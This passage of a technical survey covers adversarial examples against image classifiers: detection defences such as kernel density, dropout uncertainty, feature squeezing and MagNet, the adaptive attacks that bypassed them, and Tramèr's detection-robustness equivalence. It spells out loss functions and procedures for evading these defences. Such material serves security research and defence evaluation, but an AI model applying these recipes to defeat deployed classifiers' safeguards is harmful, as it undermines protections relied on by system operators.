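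Changes along the discarded components add distance without affecting the network's output, so an attack that minimises distance avoids them. The adversarial examples for this network therefore lie almost entirely within the first components, yet they are as close to the originals as those for an ordinary network. Changing late components may be convenient, but an attacker can fool a convolutional network just as easily without leaving this supposed trace.

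### Statistics of the hidden layers

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for the trace inside the classifier. They first applied principal component analysis to a late layer of VGG, an ImageNet network. Some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average along the least important directions, and a second classifier using these directions separated adversarial from ordinary images with over 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned this method because they realised that these directions barely affect the label, so an attacker who knew of the defence could erase the trace. The same objection applies to Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

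Their final detector summarises the output of each convolutional layer by its extreme values, its quartiles and the average size of its principal-component coefficients. A linear classifier checks each layer in turn, and the detector accepts an image as soon as it looks ordinary at any layer. On adversarial images made with L-BFGS, the detector was 83.4% accurate for AlexNet and 90.7% for VGG.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained it on images from their own L2 attack. On MNIST, the first stage detected 62% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it detected 56% and wrongly flagged 40%. Flagging images at random would make the two rates equal, so the first stage was only moderately better than guessing, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

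Carlini and Wagner also reported false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole chain, but these figures probably do not apply to the published design. They describe a chain that rejects an image if any stage finds it suspicious, whereas Li and Li's version rejects an image only if every stage does. If five independent stages each performed like the first one on MNIST, a chain in which any stage can reject would flag 90% of ordinary images. Requiring all five to agree would reduce that to 0.7%, but the chain would then catch only 9% of adversarial images.

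The detector would fail under either rule unless its later stages were much better than the first. The later stages might have been better, since the accuracy of single layers in AlexNet ranged from 57.5% to 79% in Li and Li's tests. Carlini and Wagner also did not test the detector on ImageNet, which Li and Li had used to develop it. They argued that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, which is true but does not show how well this detector would work on ImageNet.

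### Comparing whole sets of images

Grosse and colleagues, who proposed the extra class for adversarial images, also set an easier task. The defender has one set of images known to be ordinary and another that is either all ordinary or all adversarial, and only has to decide which. They used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its usual form it relies on a kernel *k*, a function that rates the similarity of two images:

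$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(x,x') + \text{mean } k(y,y') - 2\,\text{mean } k(x,y).$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are different images from the first set, and *y* and *y*′ are different images from the second. If both sets come from the same distribution, images resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is large, the tester repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recomputes the statistic. If fewer than 5% of these values exceed the original one, the tester concludes that the sets come from different distributions.

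On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues needed 50 images from the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.275, for the test to find a difference in all 200 repetitions, and 100 images from JSMA. Even with 500 images, the test failed to detect a decision-tree attack that changed one pixel on average. The test cannot identify individual adversarial images, and its power falls when an attacker mixes them with ordinary ones. Grosse and colleagues offered it mainly as a tool for studying adversarial examples.

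Carlini and Wagner used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to compare clean images with adversarial examples made by their L2 attack. They found no significant difference between sets of 100 MNIST images, and none on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images. They called MMD one of the most powerful tests of its kind and concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without substantial modification.

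A statistical test can miss a difference that exists. Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the straight-line distance between two images. If two images are a distance of 10 apart and one moves by 0.2 at right angles to the line between them, the distance grows to 10.002. The kernel's value barely changes, however much the move affects the classifier's output.

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. The test with a Gaussian kernel again failed to detect a difference between ordinary and adversarial images. It succeeded when they replaced that kernel with one that compares the images' features in a late layer of a trained classifier, and tuned the new kernel to be as sensitive as possible.

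Gao and colleagues also corrected a flaw that had favoured the defender. The shuffling procedure requires the images in a set to be independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial examples from one original. The ordinary test's false alarm rate then exceeds the intended 5%. They used a different resampling method that accounts for this dependence.

Carlini and Wagner's negative result therefore depended partly on the kernel they used. This does not conflict with their wording, since changing the kernel and the space it works in is a significant modification. However, all six attacks in the repeated experiment target only the classifier, so detecting the images they produce is much easier than stopping an attacker who also targets the test. Research on such tests continues, and *USAD* (2026) describes using features from the attacked classifier, usually from its second-to-last layer,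 as existing practice.

### Density among the training images

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and many researchers picture this part as a thin, curved surface. Moving along the surface changes what an image shows. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that because an adversarial change leaves the content alone, it must push the image off the surface.

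They measured this in the classifier's last hidden layer, where they expected the surface to be simpler. Let φ(*x*) be that layer's output for image *x*, *t* the label that the classifier gives, and *X*ₜ the set of training images with that label. The kernel density is

$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. A detector flags the image if the density is below a threshold. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would give the least typical images the highest scores. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the sum and one at distance 2 contributes 0.02. Without the minus sign, they would contribute 1.28 and 54.6.

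Feinman and colleagues tested the idea on several attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. For that attack, the adversarial version had a lower density than the original in 98.4% of cases on MNIST and 92.4% on CIFAR-10. But when Carlini and Wagner used their L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the closest adversarial example had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases, so it looked more natural by this measure.

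Both results can be correct, because the experiments used different attacks and different networks. Feinman and colleagues' L0 images on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 change of 2.70, while the L2 attack needed about 0.17 on the network in Carlini and Wagner's detector study. The density also depends on the label, since an adversarial image labeled "ship" is compared with training images of ships. Feinman and colleagues had observed on MNIST that the density for the wrong class rises during an attack. They expected the image to approach that class without reaching it, but the method does not guarantee this.

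On MNIST the detector did catch images from the L2 attack, so Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack by adding a second loss:

$$\text{minimise } \|x-x'\|_2^2 + c\,\bigl(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\bigr), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\bigl(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\ 0\bigr).$$

Here ℓ is the usual logit loss. The logarithm keeps ℓ₂ from varying by many orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log KDE among the training images, so ℓ₂ is zero only when the altered image is at least as typical as half of them.

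The attack has two stages. It first finds an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually flags. It then starts from that image and minimises the full expression until the detector accepts it. Separating the stages allows a different value of *c* in each. To save time, Carlini and Wagner computed the density from a random sample of 100 training images.

The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people can begin to notice the changes. Keeping the detector's data secret did not help. The attack succeeded with the same distortion when the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%.

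The figure of 3.81 probably overstates what a real attacker would need. A defender who wanted few false alarms could not reject half of all ordinary images, so an attacker could get past the detector with a density much lower than the median. The detector still had a real effect on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner suggest it works there because it resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its similarity to known examples, and earlier work had found similar methods fairly robust on MNIST.

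### Wrong labels that a small disturbance removes

Another supposed trace is fragility. If an adversarial example's wrong label depends on a precise arrangement of tiny changes, slightly disturbing the image or the network should change that label, while an ordinary image should keep its label.

Li and Li blurred ImageNet photographs that they had already identified as adversarial, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. This put the correct class back among the top five predictions 73% of the time, compared with almost never without blurring. They called the experiment overly simplistic and used it mainly to show how easily some adversarial changes cancel out.

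The blur removed the wrong label from 80% of the low-confidence adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made without taking it into account. Raising the confidence margin enough for the wrong label to survive required about three times the distortion. An attacker who knows about the blur can avoid this extra distortion. Averaging a block of pixels is equivalent to applying a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so the attacker can treat the blur as one more layer of the classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this combined network directly, the average distortion did not increase.

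An attacker can adapt to blurring by following gradients through the blur, which leads the attack to avoid patterns that would cancel out and use smoother ones. Suppose neighbouring pixels alternate between changes of +0.1 and −0.1, like the squares of a chessboard. A 3 by 3 block contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, so averaging the block reduces the size of the change to 0.011. If all nine pixels change by +0.1, the average is still 0.1.

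### Randomly switching off neurons

Feinman and colleagues ran the classifier many times on each image with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and flagged the image if the outputs varied a lot. They meant this test to complement the density measure, which can miss an adversarial example that lies close to the training images of the wrong class.

Let *F*ᵣ(*x*) be the probabilities from run *r*, out of *L* runs. The uncertainty is the average squared length of these outputs minus the squared length of their average:

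$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|^2.$$

*U* is the variance of the probabilities, summed over the classes. It is zero if every run gives the same output. Suppose 29 of 30 runs give "cat" a probability of one and the other run gives "dog" a probability of one. The average squared length of the outputs is 1, the squared length of the average output is 0.936, and *U* is the difference, 0.064.

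Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold τ of 0.02, so a single clear disagreement of this kind is enough for the detector to flag an image. On MNIST, it caught 96% of images from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, with under 1% false positives. It caught 75% of images from the L2 attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It was the only one of the seven that worked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST against an attacker who ignored it.

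Their first adaptive attack reused the combined classifier *G* from their attacks on trained detectors. In the entry for "adversarial", the uncertainty's excess over the threshold took the place of the trained detector's score:

$$G_{\text{adversarial}} = (1 + U(x) - \tau)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i.$$

In principle the attack was correct, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images.

A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the defence worked. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to the detector's use of probabilities instead of logits to compute *U*. The uncertainty therefore barely changes until a run is about to switch labels, when it changes abruptly. As with the probability-based losses in their original attacks, no single value of *c* suits the whole search.

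They therefore stopped using *U* in the attack and aimed at what makes it small, which is agreement between the runs. They drew *K* random dropout patterns and held them fixed, which gave *K* ordinary networks with logits *Z*₁ to *Z*_K. The new loss is the sum of the usual logit losses over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right).$$

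Suppose there are three networks and κ is zero. If the target label trails by 2 in the first network, trails by 0.5 in the second and leads by 1 in the third, the loss is 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. Gradient descent then reduces the loss from the first two networks, and the third affects the updates only if the target loses its lead there. Once the target leads in all *K* networks, and *K* is large enough, it will very probably also lead in a network with a new dropout pattern. This method is described in the talk as minimising the expected loss over the defence's randomness.

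Runs that agree on the label can still produce a high *U*. If half the runs of a two-class network give the target a probability of 0.6 and half give it 0.95, every run agrees on the label, but *U* is 0.061, three times the threshold. A larger margin κ removes most of this variation by pushing the target's probability close to one in every run. Feinman and colleagues had already seen a related effect on CIFAR-10 when they ran an iterative attack well beyond the point where the label changed. Only 4% of the resulting images had higher uncertainty than their originals.

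The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest increase among the ten defences, although they report a slightly higher figure, 3.81, for kernel density. On CIFAR-10 the distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1. If spread evenly over an image, this distortion would change each value by about five levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner judged the changes imperceptible.

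Randomness makes the attack harder because each dropout pattern gives a slightly different network, and the image has to fool nearly all of them. So an attacker with full knowledge faces much the same problem as one who needs images that transfer to an unknown network. On CIFAR-10, transferable adversarial examples needed about four times as much distortion as others, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. On MNIST, images made against one randomised network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%.

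Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. Its success would depend on finding a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks, so that no single image would fool all the random versions. Feinman and colleagues had recommended using the density and uncertainty measures together, but Carlini and Wagner treated them as two detectors and described separate attacks on each.

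### How far the evidence reaches

Carlini and Wagner concluded from their experiments that no known intrinsic property distinguished adversarial examples from ordinary images. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the properties believed to be intrinsic "are in fact not". The evidence for this varies between the seven detectors.

The evidence against a statistical trace is strongest for late principal components and blurring. The attacker can remove either trace on MNIST without any additional distortion, which refutes the claim that every nearby adversarial example must carry it. The evidence against the hidden-layer statistics is good for the two datasets tested, but gives little basis for conclusions about ImageNet.

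Low density and high uncertainty are harder to judge. Adversarial examples without these traces exist, but on MNIST the attack had to move almost twice as far from the original image to find them. Nearly all adversarial examples within the smaller distance might show the trace, although a stronger attack might find closer ones that don't. On CIFAR-10, however, the density detector failed even when the attacker had not adapted to it, and the changes that evaded the uncertainty detector were still invisible.

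None of this proves that no trace exists, because the ten detectors were only the first that researchers had published, and a statistic nobody had yet tried might reveal one. The difference that Gao and colleagues later found shows that a test can miss a real trace by measuring the wrong thing. But their finding concerns sets of images from particular attacks, so it does not show that every adversarial example has a trace. An attacker can choose images that those attacks would rarely produce.

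These experiments also don't refute Grosse and colleagues' argument that the two distributions must differ. But for a detector to work, the difference must be detectable without the true labels and too hard for the attacker to remove.

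## Does combining defences or cleaning the input help?

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, tested three combinations of weak defences to see whether one defence would catch what evaded the others. The inventors of two of the combinations had chosen parts meant to make up for each other's weaknesses, and He and colleagues assembled the third from existing detectors. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on up to 100 test images per dataset. The attack evaded all three combinations on every image. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner attacked defences that clean an image before classifying it, with much the same result.

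### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives an attacker room to work. Their detector removes some of the detail and checks whether the classifier's output changes. They removed it mainly in two ways:

- Colour reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. A pixel at 0.40 becomes 0.43, and so does the same pixel after an attacker has raised it to 0.45.
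- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. If one pixel in a 2 by 2 window is white and the other three are black, the result is black.

Colour reduction mostly erases small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing erases large changes to a few. The detector runs the classifier on the original image *x* and on each squeezed version *s*ⱼ(*x*), and adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities:

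$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j \sum_i \left| F(x)_i - F(s_j(x))_i \right|.$$

The score lies between 0 and 2. If a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 before squeezing and 0.2 after, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), Xu and colleagues tested a detector that used only median smoothing against Carlini and Wagner's three attacks. Half of the test images were adversarial. The detector was right about 98.80% of images on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, where it wrongly flagged 20% of the ordinary images. They blamed the weaker result on their CIFAR-10 classifier, which was only 78% accurate.

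The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the detector. Xu and colleagues said that the attacks were easy to counter partly because they change an image so little.

### Evading both squeezers

He and colleagues attacked median smoothing by treating the filter as one more layer of the classifier. Colour reduction was harder to attack because rounding has no useful gradient. They ran the attack on the network without the rounding, checked at every step whether the current image would still fool the classifier after rounding, and restarted from many random points. They attacked the combined detector by following the gradients of the plain and smoothed branches together, and kept only images that scored below 0.3076, a threshold from an early version of Xu and colleagues' work.

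The table gives the average L2 distortion. Colour reduction kept 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10, and smoothing used a 2 by 2 window.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10 the evading images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so by the detector's measure they were more ordinary than real photographs. On MNIST the combination did make the attack harder. Evading it took a distortion of 4.76, which He and colleagues call very small, but people can begin to notice changes on MNIST at about 3.8.

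The last two CIFAR-10 figures cannot both be close to the true minimum distortion. An image evades the combined detector only if the classifier gives nearly the same output with and without colour reduction. Unless two classes are almost tied, such an image also fools a classifier given only the colour-reduced version. Fooling colour reduction alone therefore cannot require much more distortion than fooling the combination, so 0.945 is a loose upper bound. The attack on colour reduction missed closer adversarial examples, probably because it had no gradient indicating which changes would survive rounding. The smoothed branch may have guided the attack on the combination towards such changes by favouring broad changes over fine ones.

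In an appendix to the preprint, He and colleagues also report a different attack on the same colour reduction. This attack searches directly among images that use only the permitted levels. It too succeeded on every image, but with an average distortion of 2.32.

### The reply, and a simpler attack

Xu and colleagues reran the adaptive attack on their own MNIST network with a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the one He and colleagues had used. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and targeted attacks succeeded on 44% or 24%, depending on the target. Choosing the rounding cutoff at random reduced the untargeted figure to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%.

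They also objected that many of the successful images were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. They clipped the changes to this limit instead of designing an attack for it, so the figure may be too low. But 1-bit colour does give some protection. A change of 0.3 cannot push a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the cutoff of 0.5, and most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Colour photographs would be less protected because many of their pixels fall in between.

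An attacker did not need to know anything about the detector. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the published thresholds and raised the confidence margin κ of the ordinary L2 attack. At κ = 10, the value in the original tests, the attack never evaded the MNIST detector. At κ = 40, it succeeded on 87% to 100% of images, depending on the target. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 94% to 98% at κ = 50, with average distortions of 1.4 to 2.1. These distortions are several times as large as the adaptive attack's, but the attacker only had to change one setting.

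### An ensemble of specialists

The second combination relies on disagreement between classifiers. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that adversarial images of a given class tend to be misclassified into only a few other classes. For each of the ten classes, they collected the wrong labels that accounted for at least 80% of these errors, then trained one specialist network on only those classes and another on all the remaining classes. They also trained a generalist on all ten classes, for a total of 21 networks.

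Each class is covered by the generalist and exactly ten specialists. If all eleven vote for that class, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 classifiers, which usually gives low confidence, so the system can reject the image. Abbasi and Gagné found that most misclassified adversarial images got a confidence below 0.5. They had made these images on a separate network, so no attack had yet been designed to get all eleven votes for a wrong class.

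He et al. minimised the distance from the original image together with the summed logit losses of every network that could output the target class. They counted an adversarial image as successful only if the system's confidence in the wrong label exceeded 0.9997, its average on ordinary images. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image tried, with an average distortion of 3.87. Fooling a single network with comparable confidence took 3.65, so the 20 additional networks increased the required distortion by 6%. Part of this increase may come from the slightly lower confidence, 0.9990, they required of the single network. They did not test CIFAR-10, because the ensemble's networks were too inaccurate on that dataset to be confident about ordinary images.

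*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), a follow-up on the same idea, reports that white-box attacks succeeded considerably less often against specialists than against a single network. As with defensive distillation, a lower success rate does not show how far the nearest adversarial example is from the original input.

### Three detectors joined

He and colleagues' third combination joined the Gong and Metzen detectors, which are both trained networks, with Feinman's density measure. It flagged an image if any of the three did. They used the highest of the three scores in the combined classifier *G* from Carlini and Wagner's detector study. On CIFAR-10 the average distortion rose about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. A distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over the image would change each value by less than one level out of 255.

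To explain why the combination added so little, they made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tried them on the other two. The table gives the share that evaded each detector.

| Made to evade | Evades Gong | Evades Metzen | Evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector was almost redundant because nearly every image that evaded one of the trained networks also evaded Feinman's detector. Images that evaded one trained network evaded the other only about half the time, so transfer is a weaker explanation for those two.

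He and colleagues say that evading the combination took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest single detector, but they don't report the distortion for each of the three detectors separately on this network. In Carlini and Wagner's earlier tests on CIFAR-10, Gong's detector had raised the distortion by 24% and Metzen's by 34%. Those tests used a different baseline, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the small effects of the two detectors may have added up.

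### MagNet: reject what is far, repair what is near

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, proposed a defence that never sees an adversarial example in training. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and trains them only on ordinary images. An autoencoder should copy an ordinary image well and an unusual one badly. MagNet uses this in two ways:

1. A detector measures the difference between the image and its copy, and rejects the image if the difference is too large. On CIFAR-10, further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its copy.
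2. If no detector objects, a "reformer" passes the copy to the classifier in place of the image. Meng and Chen expected the copy to lie closer to ordinary images, with the adversarial change mostly gone.

MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of adversarial images on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10 when Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack targeted the undefended classifier. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

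Meng and Chen claimed security in what they called the grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the classifier completely and the defence's design, training data and procedure, but not the defence's parameters. To make those parameters hard to guess, they trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling each other, and picked one at random for each test image. They did not claim security against an attacker who knows everything. When they ran the attack on their own reformer, every image fooled it.

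In their test, adversarial images made for one autoencoder almost always failed against another, and the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. If the defence picks one of eight autoencoders at random, it picks the one the attacker used one time in eight, so overall accuracy should be about 7/8 of 92.5%, or 81%. They measured 80% to 82%. But this attacker had targeted a single autoencoder with κ = 0, and someone who knew about the random choice would prepare for all eight.

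Carlini and Wagner did this in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, and kept to the grey-box rules. They never used the defender's 16 autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and looked for one image that would fool all 32:

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{32} \ell\bigl(R_j(x')\bigr) + d\sum_{j=1}^{32} \max\bigl(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\ 0\bigr).$$

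*R*ⱼ(*x*′) is the copy that autoencoder *j* makes, and ℓ is the usual logit loss, computed on that copy with κ = 1. *D*ⱼ is the detector's score and τⱼ its threshold. Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds of their substitute detectors to reject 1% of ordinary images, while the defender's rejected only 0.1%. An image that passed the stricter substitutes therefore had some margin against the real detectors.

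The images transferred to the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. As with the random dropout patterns, an image that fools enough of the attacker's copies will very probably fool a new one. Hiding the parameters protects a defence only if new copies differ in ways the attacker cannot learn from their own copies.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, weakened the claim further. Their attacker did not know about MagNet and penalised the sum of absolute pixel changes, as in EAD. The resulting images easily bypassed MagNet on both datasets.

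### Two more defences from the same note

APE-GAN also repairs images before classification, but Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained its repairing network on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method. A second network learns to tell repaired images from clean originals, and the repairing network learns to fool it while keeping each pixel close to the original. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on the undefended classifier succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Repairing the attacked images reduced the error rate to 1.5% on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10.

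Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat proposed a method that needs less computation in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They add fresh Gaussian noise to each training image, so that the network also trains on points around it. They also cap the output of each neuron at 1, which limits how much a small change can grow from layer to layer. They claimed that successful attacks would become visible, but did not promise perfect security.

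Carlini and Wagner's existing attack succeeded every time against both defences. For APE-GAN, they computed the logit loss on the repaired image, which treats the repairing network as the classifier's first layer. For the combination of noise and capped neurons, they ran the L2 attack unchanged. The table shows the average distortion with and without each defence. The values without a defence differ because the networks are different.

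| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 1.64 → 2.25 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 → 2.17 | 0.43 → 0.72 |
| Noise and capped neurons | 2.04 → 2.58 | 0.56 → 0.67 |

Carlini and Wagner summarise the increase as about 30% for all three defences, which is a fair average, but the individual increases range from 6% to 67%. Capping the neurons added nothing once the network had trained on noise. On MNIST, training on noise alone did slightly better than combining the two, at 2.66.

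They also found that APE-GAN moved the images that beat it further from the originals. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 away from the originals and the "repaired" ones 5.8, because the attack had made the repairing network strengthen the faint lines it was supposed to remove. They do not explain why these distances exceed the averages in the table.

### When a combination could help

An image that defeats a combination of defences must fool the classifier and evade every component. It is therefore at least as far from the original as the nearest image that fools the classifier and evades the strongest component. If the components fail on the same images near the original, the combination is hardly better than its strongest component, but it can be much stronger if no nearby image evades them all, even when each component is weak.

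Feature squeezing did not meet this condition. Its two squeezers complemented each other against existing attacks, since each countered a type that the other missed, but an attacker can choose changes that are neither very faint nor confined to isolated pixels. Warren He and colleagues concluded that a defender has to build components to cover each other's weaknesses, and not "simply assemble them blindly".

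The components of a defence can all fail on the same image even when attacks on one rarely transfer to another. In the MagNet results, images made for one autoencoder rarely fooled another, but images that fooled all of them were only 50% further from the originals than images that fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The tester therefore has to search for an image that defeats every component at once.

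Later work supports the condition but does not show that it is easy to meet. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reviews evidence that ensembles are more robust when their members rarely make mistakes on the same inputs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that standard projected gradient descent found images that fooled every member of an ensemble with a shared architecture. An ensemble that chose randomly among more varied models resisted that attack, but under AutoAttack, a widely used set of stronger attacks, it was slightly less accurate than its members were on average.

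"Ensemble everything everywhere", a recent defence, shows one network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from several of its layers, and merges the predictions with an unusual voting rule. Under AutoAttack, it still classified 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when no pixel could change by more than 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, replaced the voting rule with a plain average while computing the attack, averaged the gradients over the random noise, and tested the resulting images on the full defence. With more attack steps and a logit-based loss, this reduced accuracy to 11%.

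Zhang and colleagues do count one method that combines predictions, randomised smoothing, among the few approaches that have held up. It trains a network on noisy images and takes a vote over the network's predictions for many noisy copies of each input, often about a thousand. All the votes come from the same network, so the method does not depend on finding components with different weaknesses. The evidence for it is a mathematical guarantee, which holds with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter the result of the vote.

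## Is detection easier than correct classification?

Researchers turned to detectors largely because they expected adversarial examples to be easier to recognise than to classify correctly. In 2021 Tramèr proved that the advantage amounts to a factor of two in distortion. One can turn any detector that withstands changes of size ε into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, and vice versa. Both constructions ignore computing time, so they are of little use as defences, but they let a reader judge a detector's reported results without attacking it.

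### Counting a rejection as a success

A robust classifier must give the correct label to every image within distance ε of an ordinary one. A detector has one more answer available, "reject", written ⊥, and may give it for any altered image. Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as a single function *f*. It fails on an image *x* with correct label *y* if either of these holds:

- It rejects the unaltered image or gives it a wrong label.
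- Somewhere within distance ε there is an altered image that it accepts and labels wrongly.

The robust risk with rejection is the share of images on which *f* fails:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{rej}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\, f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat x) \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x) \le \epsilon \,\right].$$

Without the first condition, a defender could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. One minus this risk is the robust accuracy with rejection.

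### From a detector to a classifier

The construction follows an old idea from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits only 0 or 10, and noise may shift the number. The receiver can detect any error smaller than 10, because such an error can't turn one valid number into the other. To correct an error, the receiver picks the nearest valid number, which is right as long as the error is below 5. If noise turns a 0 into a 6, the receiver still notices the error but wrongly corrects it to 10.

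Tramèr's classifier does the same with an image $\hat x$ that someone may have altered:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take an ordinary image *x* on which the detector does not fail at distance ε, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within ε of *x*. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, since *x* itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts *x*. The search may find some other image *x*′ instead, but

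$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so *x*′ is also close enough to *x* for its label to be correct. The classifier therefore succeeds at distance ε/2 on every image where the detector succeeds at distance ε. It is also at least as accurate on ordinary images, because it repeats the detector's label whenever there is one.

In the example with numbers, a detector that accepts only 0 and 10 withstands shifts of up to 9.8. If an attacker shifts 0 to 4.9, the classifier searches up to 4.9 in each direction for a number the detector accepts. It finds 0 but not 10, which is 5.1 away.

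### From a classifier to a detector

For the reverse direction, suppose a classifier is robust at distance ε/2. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. An altered image can get through with a wrong label only if the classifier gives that same label to every image within ε/2 of it. But the classifier gives the correct label to every image within ε/2 of the original. If the two images are at most ε apart, the point halfway between them would need both labels, which is impossible.

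A classifier that separates 0 from 10 with a threshold at 5 is robust to shifts of up to 4.9. The detector built from it rejects every input from 0.1 to 9.9, so it still rejects an input that an attacker has shifted from 0 to 9.8.

This direction, unlike the other, reduces accuracy on ordinary images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects ordinary images that lie close to a boundary.

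Tramèr states both results for any measure of distance, but the second proof relies on a point halfway between two images, which always exists for L2 and L∞ but not for L0. No two images differ in half a pixel, so every accurate classifier is robust at an L0 distance of 1/2. A detector built from such a classifier would reject nothing and miss every attack that changes one pixel.

### A plausibility test for detectors

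Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. By the theorem, the detector can be turned into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, though a very slow one. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without additional data reached about 79% at 4/255. Most researchers would be suspicious of a classifier that beat it by eleven points, and Tramèr argues that they should be just as suspicious of the detector.

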